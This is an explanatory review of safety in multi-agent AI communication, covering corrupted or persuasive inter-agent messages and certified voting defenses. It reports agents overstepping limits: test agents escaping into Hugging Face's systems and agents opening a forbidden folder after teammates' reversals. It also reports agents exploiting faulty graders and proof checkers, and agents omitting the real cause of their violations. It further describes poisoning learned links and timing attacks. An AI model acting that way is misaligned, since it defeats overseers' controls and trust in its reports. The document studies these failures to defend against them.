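When a trained link replaced text between agents, harmful compliance rose from 4.4 to 31.1 in a team of two, from 3.2 to 31.7 in a chain of three, and from 12.5 to 20.8 in a team where two experts reported to a third agent. Nobody had attacked these teams or trained them on harmful material.

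A likely cause is that training rewarded the links for getting problems solved but never for preserving refusals. In the two-agent team, the probability that the receiver would start its response to a harmful request with a refusal was 0.84 with text and 0.29 with the link. Making the receiver start with the word "Sorry" reduced harmful compliance from 31.1 to 1.6, which shows that it could still refuse. Learned control policies have a similar problem when all their training messages are benign.

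Deliberate tampering did more damage. When about 10% of the links' training examples were harmful, average compliance across the three teams rose from 27.9 to 58.2. An attack that rewarded the links for harmful answers as well as for useful ones raised average compliance to 76.9, while accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 67.2% to 71.0%. An operator who checked only the team's task performance could miss the attack.

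Huzaifa and colleagues repaired most of the damage without changing the language models by retraining the links to reward refusals of harmful requests and correct answers to ordinary questions. Average harmful compliance across nine compromised teams fell from 70.3 to 4.8, slightly below the 6.7 that the three teams averaged with text. Mathematics accuracy was about the same as before the attacks, but accuracy on a difficult science test was 33.6%, down from 36.4%.

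These results come from small open models with one to eight billion parameters. The failure also differs from the one in Huang and colleagues' robots, because here the user made the harmful request, and the link weakened the receiver's refusal without supplying a false report.

### When teammates set a bad example

Agents can also influence each other by example. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, an engineer at the security company Check Point, quotes one agent's message from the incident: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The message suggests that peers influenced the agent, but the agent might have done the same alone.

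Check Point tested this in an experiment published in October 2026. An agent had to write a report that required a file from a folder it was forbidden to open. The correct response was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers. The researchers also tuned the situation so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. This makes any influence easier to detect, but probably also larger than it would be if the choice were clearer.

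The agent broke the rule less often when teammates argued for breaking it. The violation rate was 33% without such arguments. It fell to 11% when teammates insisted that someone had lifted the ban, to 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the downsides, and to 17% when a teammate asked for a favour in return for earlier help.

Reversals, by contrast, increased violations. In these tests, teammates first agreed to obey the rule and later reported that they had opened the folder, but did not ask the agent to do the same. The violation rate was 44% with no reversals, 74% with four and 98% with eight.

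Laurmaa suggests that the agent may treat a reversal as new information but an argument as pressure. If so, the agent may be counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the odds that someone has really lifted the ban are 1 to 50, and each reversal is twice as likely if they have as if they haven't. Eight independent reversals would raise the odds to 256 to 50, a probability of about 84%. If all eight had a single cause, the odds should rise only to 2 to 50, or about 4%. In the experiment, the researchers' script caused all the reversals, so they resemble a shared fault.

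In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never named a teammate's behaviour as its reason, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation. An agent's own account could therefore leave out the main influence, so investigators would need to see which messages it had read. The experiment used one model and one situation, so the 98% figure may not be typical.

Other evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond Check Point's set-up. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which programming agents were told not to get around a faulty automated test. In one experiment, 94% of agents broke this rule after seeing a colleague's shortcut that the grading system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only legitimate work.

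A single persistent agent can also shift a group through argument alone. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) describes work by Samira Abedini and colleagues, who found that a model of human opinion also described discussions among language-model agents well. In its standard form, agent i's opinion at the next step is

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) × (the weighted average of the other agents' opinions at step t)

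Here sᵢ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the agent holds to its first opinion. Suppose one attacker always gives the opinion 1, while four honest agents start at 0 and give all their teammates equal weight. If s is 0 for the honest agents, they all eventually reach 1. They settle at 0.69 if s is 0.1, and at 0.2 if s is 0.5. More stubborn agents are safer from a persistent liar, but they would also be slower to accept a correction from the one teammate who was right.

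### Agents that refused bad messages

Some newer models resist bad messages much better than those in the robot experiments. In Vaid's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw a colleague's accepted shortcut. TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* reports a test by the company AE Studio in which programming agents had to repair a service while guarding a secret key. Other agents offered them the solution in exchange for revealing the key and running an untrusted script. The programming agents revealed the key in 15% of these trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary forum. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every such request in 50 trials.

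Even with 50 refusals out of 50, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. The cheaper models in the same test revealed most of the secrets. This matters because a team may include both kinds of model, and an attacker can target the weaker one.

Recognising a bad message does not always stop an agent from acting on it. Techno-Science's *Ces agents IA repèrent le piège… puis tombent quand même dedans* describes an experiment with 80 agents in eight simulated worlds. Some agents identified malicious content and warned their neighbours but kept interacting with it. In one case, agents visited a malicious address about 46 hours after the attack because they had stored it in memory. A safety test that ended soon after the attack would have missed these visits.

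Warnings can still help a team. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% after researchers planted one violation, but warnings from agents that kept the rule limited its spread. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a similar case in a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the checking software, and others learned the trick from a shared library and private messages. Some agents then checked suspicious proofs, warned other agents and proposed fixes. Both the trick and the warnings spread through communication between agents, so cutting it off would have blocked both.

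## When is it safer to ignore messages?

An agent that ignores a message avoids harm if the message is false but misses a benefit if it is true. Whether ignoring messages is better depends on how often they are corrupted and how large that harm is compared with the benefit.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a message is corrupted with probability e. Compared with ignoring the message, following it gains the agent B if it is benign and loses L if it is corrupted. On average, following is worth

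(1 − e)B − eL

This is positive when B is greater than e(B + L), so following pays when

e < B/(B + L)

As an illustration, let B be 2 and L be 50. The limit is 2/52, or about 3.8%, which is one message in 26.

Now add a check that catches 95% of corrupted messages but also wrongly rejects 10% of benign ones. The agent ignores whatever the check rejects, so it gains 2 from 90% of benign messages and loses 50 from 5% of corrupted ones. The average becomes

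(1 − e) × 0.9 × 2 − e × 0.05 × 50 = 1.8(1 − e) − 2.5e

This is positive when e is below 1.8/4.3, or about 42%. At that rate, 3.8% of the messages that pass the check are corrupted, which equals the original limit. The table shows the average value per message for the same illustrative numbers.

| Corrupted messages | Follow all | Follow those that pass the check | Ignore all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.95 | 1.80 | 0 |
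| 1% | 1.48 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 10% | −3.20 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 50% | −24.00 | −0.35 | 0 |

When corruption is very rare, the check does more harm by rejecting good messages than it prevents. With these numbers, it becomes a net benefit at a corruption rate of about 0.4%.

The 95% figure has to hold for the messages an attacker actually sends. If an adaptive attacker gets half of its messages past the check, the limit drops from 42% to 6.7%. If all of them pass, the limit is 3.5%, slightly worse than with no check, because the agent still discards a tenth of its benign messages.

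### Can information make an agent worse off?

*Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth) explains I. J. Good's 1967 proof that an agent choosing the action with the best average outcome cannot expect to do worse by looking at free information first. This suggests that an agent never needs to ignore anything. If a stranger offers a tip on a horse race, the listener learns only what the stranger said, and can allow for the chance that the stranger is lying. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to uncertain information.

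The proof assumes that the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth shows that an agent without that certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. In one of Neth's examples, a bet on either of two horses wins $1 or loses $2. The horses seem equally good, so it is best not to bet. A weather report would make one horse 75% likely to win, and a bet on that horse would then be worth 25 cents on average. But if the bettor misreads the report and backs the other horse, the bet loses $1.25 on average. Hearing the report is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of misreading it is below one in six, which is the result of the same formula with B at 0.25 and L at 1.25.

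A policy trained without false messages may misinterpret them, like the bettor who may misread the report. Also, an engineer decides whether to connect the policy to other agents, and Neth notes that Good's argument does not work when one person decides whether someone else should get information.

Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can also fail when probabilities are imprecise. An operator may know only that between 1% and 10% of messages are corrupted. In the example above, following every message is then worth anything from 1.48 to −3.20, so the operator can't use the break-even rule to decide whether to follow them.

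Even benign messages can lower performance. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a language model with a wide view of a task send short messages to a smaller model that chose the next step. The messages raised the smaller model's accuracy from 63.3% to 77.5% on a coding test where it often lacked context, but lowered it from 88.9% to 65.3% on a tool-use test where it usually had what it needed. The effect depends on the models as well as the task. When GPT-4o-mini received messages from a different sender, its accuracy on the tool-use test rose from 80.3% to 100%.

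Xie and colleagues also built a selector that can skip a message when the predicted benefit is small. In a small test of 36 tool-use steps, it reached 100% accuracy, compared with 81% when the sender always sent a message. On 300 coding steps it reached 73.7%, compared with 65.0% with no messages and 78.7% with all of them, so skipping lost more than a third of the gain from using every message.

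In *MUTE*, Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate B for each message as the team's expected reward with the message minus the expected reward without it. They trained agents to stop sending low-value messages, which removed 80% to 90% of the traffic in simulated tasks while performance stayed comparable to that of leading methods. But by this measure, two messages with the same content can each be worth almost nothing, because losing either one does little harm. The method aims to keep only one of them, and the receiver then has no second copy to compare it with.

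### The same message, delivered and withheld

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) measured the benefit and harm of messages in teams of language-model agents that were not under attack. One or more agents considered a workplace task, such as making a payment, and wrote a recommendation for the agent that would act. Zhu saved each recommendation and tested the acting agent with that recommendation, with a neutral message in the same format, and with no message.

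The acting agent chose to proceed at once, to check a requirement (such as an approval) before proceeding, or to do nothing. A program then carried out that choice in two versions of the task, one where the requirement was met and one where it was not. Fixed rules determined whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had broken the policy.

In 48 tasks, the agent could do the task without a message because the safe option was already on its list. Zhu ran each task five times with each of four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super), giving 960 matched cases for each team size. In another 12 tasks, or 240 cases, the agent needed the message to learn where to look up the requirement.

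| Result | Real message | Neutral message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could manage alone, team of four: violations when the requirement was unmet | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Same teams: tasks completed when the requirement was met | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| Could manage alone, team of two: violations when the requirement was unmet | 31.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Same teams: tasks completed when the requirement was met | 97.1% | 66.7% | 56.9% |
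| Needed the message: tasks completed safely when the requirement was unmet | 88.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% |

In teams of four, the real message raised violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the neutral one (95% confidence interval 13.1 to 19.5). When the agent needed the information, delivering the message raised safe completion by 74.2 points compared with no message (66.7 to 81.2) and cut violations from 10% to none. When the message gave the wrong place to look, the agent completed the task safely in only one of 240 cases.

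Agents without the message broke few rules partly because they often did nothing. In a follow-up with 959 saved recommendations, agents did nothing 293 times after a neutral message and 39 times after the real one. When the requirement was unmet, the real message therefore increased both violations and safe completions, which rose from 63.2% to 73.2%.

Nearly all the harm came from the content of the recommendation. When advised to check first, the agent broke the policy in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 when it got a neutral message instead. When advised to proceed at once, it broke the policy in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when it got a neutral message. Ignoring every recommendation would have prevented most of those 218 violations, but it would also have discarded the advice to check first, which prevented others.

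Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended proceeding immediately. When the requirement was met, its messages raised completion by 41 points, and they didn't add violations. But Sonnet 5 both wrote and received each message, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would resist bad advice from a different model.

Zhu tested two simple safeguards on 192 of the recommendations. Telling the agent to treat recommendations as evidence without authority cut violations by 9.4 percentage points and completed tasks by 17.7. Telling it to check requirements before choosing an action cut both by 8.9 points. If a violation does 25 times as much harm as a completed task does good, and only these two effects count, the instruction to check requirements is worth using when more than 3.8% of tasks have an unmet requirement. The instruction to treat recommendations as evidence is worth using only above 7%.

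Zhu built an unmet requirement into one version of every task, so the 21.4% figure does not estimate how often real agents break rules. No human reviewers checked whether the synthetic tasks were realistic, and the agent could not see a first result before deciding what to do next. The 74.2-point gain comes from only 12 tasks, which Zhu designed to require the message. Zhu also planned the safeguard tests after seeing earlier results, and 7% of the 192 cases produced different actions when the same prompt ran again.

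### When an attacker chooses the moment

The break-even rule treats corruption as equally likely at every moment. That may be reasonable for random interference, but an attacker can wait until a false message would do the most harm. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes an attacker who can act at only a few time steps and chooses them to minimise the agent's reward. In a driving simulator, this kind of attack needed about 80 steps to succeed, while the attack in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) needed one. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that looks 20 steps ahead to find the most damaging time to start. These attacks did not target messages, but timing mattered just as much for the false messages in Standen and colleagues'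 traffic game.

For example, suppose an agent receives 1,000 messages and gains 2 by following each true one. If a message is false, following it loses 10 in 990 of the cases and 4,010 in the other ten, an average of 50. If ten messages are corrupted at random, an agent that follows every message gains 1,480 on average. If an attacker corrupts the ten with the largest potential losses, the agent loses 38,120, even though the corruption rate is still 1%.

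If the agent ignores messages at the ten dangerous moments and the attacker corrupts ten others, the agent gains 1,860. It is therefore better to calculate a separate limit for each decision, based on the harm a false message could do at that moment. This works less well when true messages are also most useful at the dangerous moments, as when a van hides a pedestrian. A sender's good record gives limited reassurance, because an attacker can send true messages until a dangerous moment comes.

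### Losses that cannot be undone

Using averages also means assuming that later gains can make up for a loss. If a crash puts a robot out of use, L must include everything the robot would have gained afterwards. With 10,000 messages still to come, each worth 2, L is at least 20,000 and the limit falls to about 0.01%. Where people could die, many small gains in efficiency may not justify any risk, however low.

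Agents that are safe on average can still have dangerous episodes. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) presents a method for training teams to keep a safety cost, such as the number of casualties in a simulated battle, below a limit. The method raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour whenever a measured episode exceeds the limit, which controls the long-run average. But an average cost of 25 could mean 25 in every episode, or zero in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. The policy also learns from a model's cost predictions, which were too low in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in two of the set-ups.

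A worst-case standard judges each choice by its worst possible result. Sun and colleagues use this standard when they ask for a policy that holds up against every attack on a minority of messages. Without some limit on the attacker, the standard can be too strict to be useful, because it would rule out a helpful message with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash.

A designer can combine the two standards by letting the agent use messages only to choose among actions that its own sensors show to be safe. For example, a message could make a car slow down but never make it drive faster than its own view of the road allows. This caps L while keeping part of B.

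### Warnings and reassurances

Ignoring a message can also have a terrible worst case. Suppose we swap the earlier numbers, so that following a true warning saves 50 and following a false one wastes 2. The limit is now 50/52, so following warnings is better on average even if 96% of them are false. The earlier check discards one true warning in ten, so here it would do more harm than good unless more than about 72% of warnings were false.

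*Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) gives two examples from disaster response, where agents pass news to one another. A gas-leak alert has to spread quickly, but a false report of a safe zone could lead people or robots into danger. The paper suggests that agents might require confirmation from two sources. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends acting on new information only after several independent peers have sent it, and expects this to add only a slight delay.

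If two independent reports each have a 10% chance of being false, both are true 81% of the time and both are false 1% of the time. An agent that acts only when they agree will therefore be wrong at most about 1.2% of the time when it acts. If a shared fault makes both reports false together, the error rate stays at 10%. Waiting for a second report works much better in the safe zone case, where the agent can stay put in the meantime, than in the gas leak case.

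An attacker can exploit both agents that obey messages and agents that ignore messages they distrust. False alarms can stop agents that obey every warning, as on Taiwan's railway, and trust poisoning makes vehicles discount messages from an honest neighbour.

### Acting alone takes practice

An agent can safely ignore messages only if it can act well without them. In *Planning Not to Talk* (2022), an ordinary team policy had a very high success rate when communication was perfect, but the rate fell significantly once communication failed more than 40% of the time. A policy designed to minimize the agents' dependence on each other kept a constant success rate as failures increased.

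Kafadar and colleagues found a similar weakness in some tasks, where agents with a standard predictor performed far worse once fewer than about 40% of messages got through. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that this happens because agents in training never had to rely almost entirely on predictions. Withholding random amounts of information during training greatly improved their performance when communication was scarce. Such training does not always make up for a total loss of messages. Kim and colleagues found that agents that had never communicated did better in that case.

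The non-communicating baseline therefore needs to be a policy trained to act without messages. Cutting off messages to a policy that depends on them makes ignoring messages look worse than it has to be. Sun and colleagues used a trained baseline when they found that some attacked agents did worse than agents without messages. In the first example, suppose this baseline scores 1 higher than the policy with its messages cut off. B then falls from 2 to 1, L rises from 50 to 51, and the limit halves to 1.9%.

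An agent may not be able to switch safely to its baseline policy at once, even if that policy is good. For example, a car that has been using messages to follow another car closely first needs to widen the gap.

### Other sources, worst actions and time

Whether an agent should ignore a message depends largely on three things. If the agent can get the information another way, B is small and the agent loses little by ignoring the message. The worst action the message could cause determines L. If the agent has time to wait or verify, it can lower e for the messages it eventually acts on.

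| Message | Another way to find out? | Worst result if the agent follows a false message | Time to verify? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blind junction is clear | Yes, by slowing down and looking | Collision | Usually | Don't rely on the message alone |
| A payment can go ahead | Yes, in the approval record | Unauthorised payment | Yes | Check the record first |
| A train must stop at once | Not quickly | Delay and some risk from hard braking | Only after stopping | Stop, then confirm |
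| An aircraft must climb or descend to avoid another | Sometimes, by looking out | A dangerous manoeuvre | No | Obey, and protect the signal itself |

Verification can be worthwhile even when it takes considerable effort. Suppose it always reveals the truth but reduces the net benefit by w per message. It beats following blindly when w is less than eL, and beats ignoring the message when w is less than (1 − e)B. With B at 2, L at 50 and w at 0.5, verification is the best choice whenever between 1% and 75% of messages are corrupted. A collision alert leaves no time for verification, so its designers have to reduce e before the message reaches the cockpit.

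## Can an agent be guaranteed protection while still using benign messages?

An agent can be guaranteed protection while still using benign messages if most of its messages are benign, but the guarantee is useful only if benign messages tend to suggest similar actions. Sun and colleagues proposed such a method, the Ablated Message Ensemble, in 2022 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR as *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (2023). The agent works out what it would do based on each of many small groups of messages, then takes the action that most groups suggest. A few corrupted messages can affect only some of the groups, so the agent does not need to know which messages are false.

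The guarantee is a certificate, a proof that the agent's action stays within stated bounds under every attack that the assumptions allow. This includes attacks nobody has thought of, which experiments cannot cover because they test only the attacks that researchers try.

### Voting over groups of messages

All messages are benign during training. At each step, the agent picks k of its N−1 messages at random and acts only on those and its own observations. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used, because only the policy's input changes. This produces a base policy that can act on any k messages.

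In use, the agent runs the base policy on every group of k messages. If it chooses from a list of actions, such as eight directions of movement, it takes the action the policy chose most often. If its action consists of numbers, such as an acceleration in two dimensions, it takes the median of each number across the groups.

In a team of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. With k = 2, the agent runs one network on each pair, or 28 times per step. If an attacker corrupts two of the messages, the other six form 15 clean pairs (pairs with no corrupted message), and the remaining 13 pairs contain at least one corrupted message.

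For numerical actions, the certificate requires more than half of the groups to be clean. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the condition is

C(N−1−C, k) > ½ × C(N−1, k)

In the example, 15 is more than 14, so the condition holds. The theorem then guarantees that each number in the agent's action lies between the lowest and highest that the base policy would choose from benign messages. When the 28 suggested values are sorted, the median is the average of the 14th and 15th. Only 13 values come from pairs with a corrupted message, so the lowest 14 and the highest 14 each include at least one clean value, and the median lies between those two clean values.

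For actions chosen from a list, the winner needs more votes than there are groups with a corrupted message:

votes for the winner > C(N−1, k) − C(N−1−C, k)

Here that means more than 13 votes. If an action gets 14 votes, at least one must come from a pair of benign messages, so the base policy would choose that action from benign messages alone. The agent has to check this condition at every step because it depends on the votes. The condition for numerical actions depends only on N, C and k, so a designer can check it in advance.

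The table shows how many groups are clean when an agent receives eight messages.

| k | Groups | Clean if 1 message is corrupted | Clean if 2 are | Clean if 3 are | Most corrupted messages with over half the groups clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

With k = 3 and two corrupted messages, only 20 of the 56 groups are clean, so the condition fails. Larger groups give the base policy more information but are more likely to include a false message. Sun and colleagues describe their method as robust to any minority of corrupted messages. In a team of nine, that means up to three, but the condition holds for three only with k = 1, when each vote uses a single message.

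Both conditions also depend on C, whose value the designer has to assume. If the designer plans for two corrupted messages and the attacker corrupts three, 18 of the 28 pairs contain a false message. An action could then get 14 votes without any coming from a clean pair.

### From single actions to total reward

Sun and colleagues extend both certificates to the reward an agent collects over time. For actions chosen from a list, if the conditions hold at every step, the total reward under attack is at least the lowest that the base policy could get from randomly chosen benign messages. This is because at every step the agent takes an action that the base policy would choose from some group of benign messages, so the base policy could have produced the same sequence of actions by drawing those groups at random.

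Sun and colleagues conclude that an attack within the limit cannot lower the agent's reward. This overstates the theorem, which guarantees only the base policy's lowest possible reward, and that may be far below its average. They suggest estimating this minimum by running the base policy during training, but such runs could easily miss it. Suppose two of the 28 pairs suggest a harmful action at each of ten steps. A base policy that picks one pair at random would take the harmful action all ten times about once in 290 billion attempts. An attacker who controls the votes of 13 other pairs can make that action win 15 to 13 every time.

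For numerical actions, the guaranteed value under attack is

V − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P)/(1 − γ)

V is the base policy's average total reward without an attack, V_max is the largest possible size of such a total, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward among actions in the benign range, and ε_P is the largest difference in the probabilities of what happens next. Even small differences can make the bound useless. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total can be at most 100, but the bound allows a loss of 109 when ε_R is 0.1 and ε_P is 0.01. Both ε_R and ε_P are also maximums over all states, so a single state where benign actions have very different consequences can make the bound useless for the whole task.

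Voting over every group of messages takes a lot of computation in large teams. An agent that receives 29 messages and uses groups of five must consider 118,755 groups at each step. Sun and colleagues therefore offer a version that votes over a random sample of the groups, but its guarantee holds only with some probability. They criticise an earlier defence for image classifiers because its probability of holding falls with each step, and their sampled version has the same weakness. If the guarantee has a 99% chance of holding at each step, it has about a 13% chance of holding for all 200 steps of an episode in their food-gathering task.

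### How defended agents performed

Sun and colleagues tested the method with k = 2 in their food, stock-management and digit-recognition tasks, where attacks had greatly reduced the rewards of undefended agents. With one or two corrupted messages, defended agents received about as much reward as they did without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer applied, but they still did better than undefended agents and agents trained against attackers.

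In the digit task, defended agents stayed accurate even when random values replaced six of the eight messages. Only one of the 28 possible pairs of messages is then clean, so the certificate cannot explain the result. The random errors probably did not push the votes towards the same wrong answer, whereas a coordinated attack would.

The method also did much better than no defence when the agent skipped the vote and used a single random pair of messages at each step. With two corrupted messages, such a pair contains a false message 46% of the time, while an undefended agent reads both false messages at every step. Part of the protection therefore seems to come from reading fewer messages.

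Sun and colleagues report that the defence worked well without the vote condition, so the high rewards do not show how often agents choosing from a list had the guarantee. The learned attacks may also not have included the worst possible attack. For numerical actions with up to two corrupted messages, the certificate covers attacks that were not tested, but only within its bounds.

Another experiment varied k, the number of messages in each group, with two corrupted messages. Larger groups improved performance when there was no attack but made agents more vulnerable to attacks. Agents with k above 2 lost the guarantee but were still more robust than undefended agents. At k = N−1, a single group contains every message, so the method becomes an ordinary undefended policy.

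How much a small k hurts performance depends on whether the agent needs to combine messages. Suppose each sender reports only its distance from an object on a flat map. Two distances usually leave two possible positions, and the agent needs a third to choose between them. With k = 2, each vote uses only two distances, even though the agent has received eight. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that meets the condition for numerical actions, and suggest that designers could train several policies with different values of k and switch between them.

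If no action wins enough votes, Sun and colleagues suggest increasing the group size k. That may help benign groups agree, but with eight messages, two of them corrupted, going from k = 2 to k = 3 raises the share of groups with a corrupted message from 46% to 64%. The agent could instead switch to a policy trained without messages, but then an attacker who can split the vote can make the agent ignore its benign messages.

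### Why most messages have to be benign

Any rule that uses only the senders' messages needs the majority condition. Suppose eight senders can all see a junction, and four report that it is clear while four report a car crossing. Either group's reports could be false. The receiver gets the same messages in both cases, so the rule leads to the same action in both, and that action is wrong in one of them. If at most three messages can be corrupted, a four–four split is impossible and the receiver can trust the larger group.

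Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved a more general result for systems that change according to known linear equations. A receiver can recover the true state despite q corrupted sensors exactly when any two possible states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker could alter q of them in one state and the other q in the other state, so that the receiver gets identical data. Adding more sensors that read the same in both states does not help.

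Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, so the receiver can collect evidence over time. A sensor that cannot distinguish two states now may distinguish them a few steps later. Sun and colleagues give the attacker more freedom by letting it corrupt different messages at every step.

When an attacker can change half or more of the measurements, the receiver does best in the worst case by ignoring them all. *Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (2014) proves this for yes-or-no questions, where the receiver should rely only on what it knew beforehand. *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2015) proves the same limit for estimating a number, and gives an explicit formula for the best estimator when the attacker controls fewer than half. In both papers, the attacker knows the true answer and every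 measurement.

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) objects to the assumption that only a limited number of channels are corrupted, and offers a different certificate. But if an attacker can change every message, a useful guarantee has to limit something else, such as the size of each change.

### The Byzantine generals problem

Receivers that have to act together face a further difficulty. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commanding general who sends an order to lieutenant generals. The commander and some of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

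With three generals, a single traitor can prevent the loyal ones from agreeing on a plan. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims to have been told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave conflicting orders. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which, because either could be framing the other, as Roughgarden (2021) explains in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3*. Lieutenant 1 therefore has to attack in case the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 has to obey the order to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

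Signatures remove the two-thirds limit, so Lamport and colleagues' method works for any number of traitors. If every order carries the commander's signature, a lieutenant cannot misreport it, and two conflicting signed orders prove that the commander is a traitor. The loyal lieutenants can then follow a default order agreed in advance.

Signatures help the lieutenants agree on what the commander said, but they do not show that it was true. Lamport and colleagues note that when computers read a faulty input device, the method can only ensure that they all use the same value, so important inputs need several devices. An honest majority is also still necessary when each participant starts with its own observation and the group must adopt the one that honest participants share. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* states that protocols with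 signatures can tolerate at most f faulty participants out of 2f + 1.

Signatures can reduce C for an agent using Sun and colleagues' method, because the agent can drop messages with invalid signatures before voting. Messages from compromised senders and faulty sensors still count towards C.

The receiver's own observations can remove the need for most messages to be benign. A car that can see the junction can reject seven false reports that the junction is clear. Fawzi and colleagues note that prior knowledge can narrow the set of possible states, and the trusted first frame in Yu and colleagues' vehicle defence provides such knowledge. The base policy in the Ablated Message Ensemble receives the agent's own observations with every group of messages, but the certificate does not ensure that the policy gives those observations enough weight. A policy trained only on benign messages may have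 learned to rely on the messages instead.

### Can a certified action still be unsafe?

The certificate limits an agent to actions that benign messages would suggest or, when actions are numerical, to the range between them. It does not prove that those actions are safe or that most benign messages support them. Suppose 13 clean pairs suggest braking and two suggest driving on. If the attacker can make the other 13 pairs suggest driving on, that action wins by 15 votes to 13 and still satisfies the certificate. With numerical actions, the same attacker can move the median to the average of the two lowest or two highest clean values.

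Lamport and colleagues considered a similar case for majority votes. They argued that a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". This is reasonable if the generals have seen the same things and judge them differently, but much less so if they disagree because only some of them can see the danger.

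The median can also be unsafe even when the certificate holds. For example, a car approaches an obstacle that it can pass on either side. Eight clean pairs suggest steering 20 degrees left and seven suggest 20 degrees right. If the attacker makes the other 13 pairs suggest going straight, both middle values are zero and the car drives into the obstacle. The certificate still holds because zero lies between the benign suggestions. Even without an attack, the median would be straight ahead if 14 pairs suggested left and 14 suggested right.

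Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the benign range may be unsafe in extreme cases. They consider such actions relatively safe in many practical problems, such as when a car drives at 45 miles an hour because benign messages suggest 40 or 50. This works on an open road, where a speed between two safe speeds is usually safe too. Choosing by vote from a list such as "left", "right" and "stop" avoids the risk of an unsafe action between two safe ones, because a vote never averages two options.

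A vote can discard a useful message when only one sender is able to provide it. Suppose only one of eight senders can see a pedestrian behind a van. With k = 2, that sender's message appears in 7 of the 28 pairs, and the other 21 can outvote it even though every message is benign. If two senders see the pedestrian, their messages appear in 13 pairs, still fewer than half. Three senders bring the number to 18. Training might partly compensate by teaching the base policy to slow down near parked vans, because it often has to act without the crucial message. The agent would then lose some of the benefit of communication whenever the road is clear.

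Fawzi and colleagues' argument shows that no other voting rule could fully solve this. A true report from a lone witness looks exactly like a false report from a compromised sender, so an agent that relies only on messages cannot both act on every such report and be protected from every false one. To tell the two apart, it needs at least three senders that could see the pedestrian if one message may be corrupted, and at least five if two may be. As with other warnings, the agent may do better to accept some false alarms.

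Sun and colleagues answer that benign messages usually contain overlapping information and so suggest similar decisions. This fits their stock task well, where 300 buyers each choose one of ten distributors at random. Each distributor therefore sees about 30 customers from the same population, and any two reports give a similar picture of demand. The answer also holds when several cars have a clear view of the same obstacle.

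This answer is less convincing for the food task, where an agent reports food only after coming across it, so the first useful report may come from a single sender. Defended agents still did well there, but ignoring a report may only delay an agent in reaching food, and average reward would barely show an occasional delay. The answer fails when only one agent can see something important, which is when communication matters most. Methods such as MUTE, which train agents not to send duplicate information, would also remove the overlap that this defence needs.

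Overlap does not protect against shared faults either, because the vote favours an error that most senders share.

The lone witness is also a problem for an extension that tries to detect attackers. Sun and colleagues compare the action that each message suggests by itself with the median suggestion. In a test with two compromised senders and six honest ones, the compromised senders' messages suggested actions further from the median. Removing those messages before the vote would let the agent use larger groups. For example, with 29 messages, three of them corrupted, the largest k that meets the condition is 5, and it rises to 8 if the agent correctly removes one false message.

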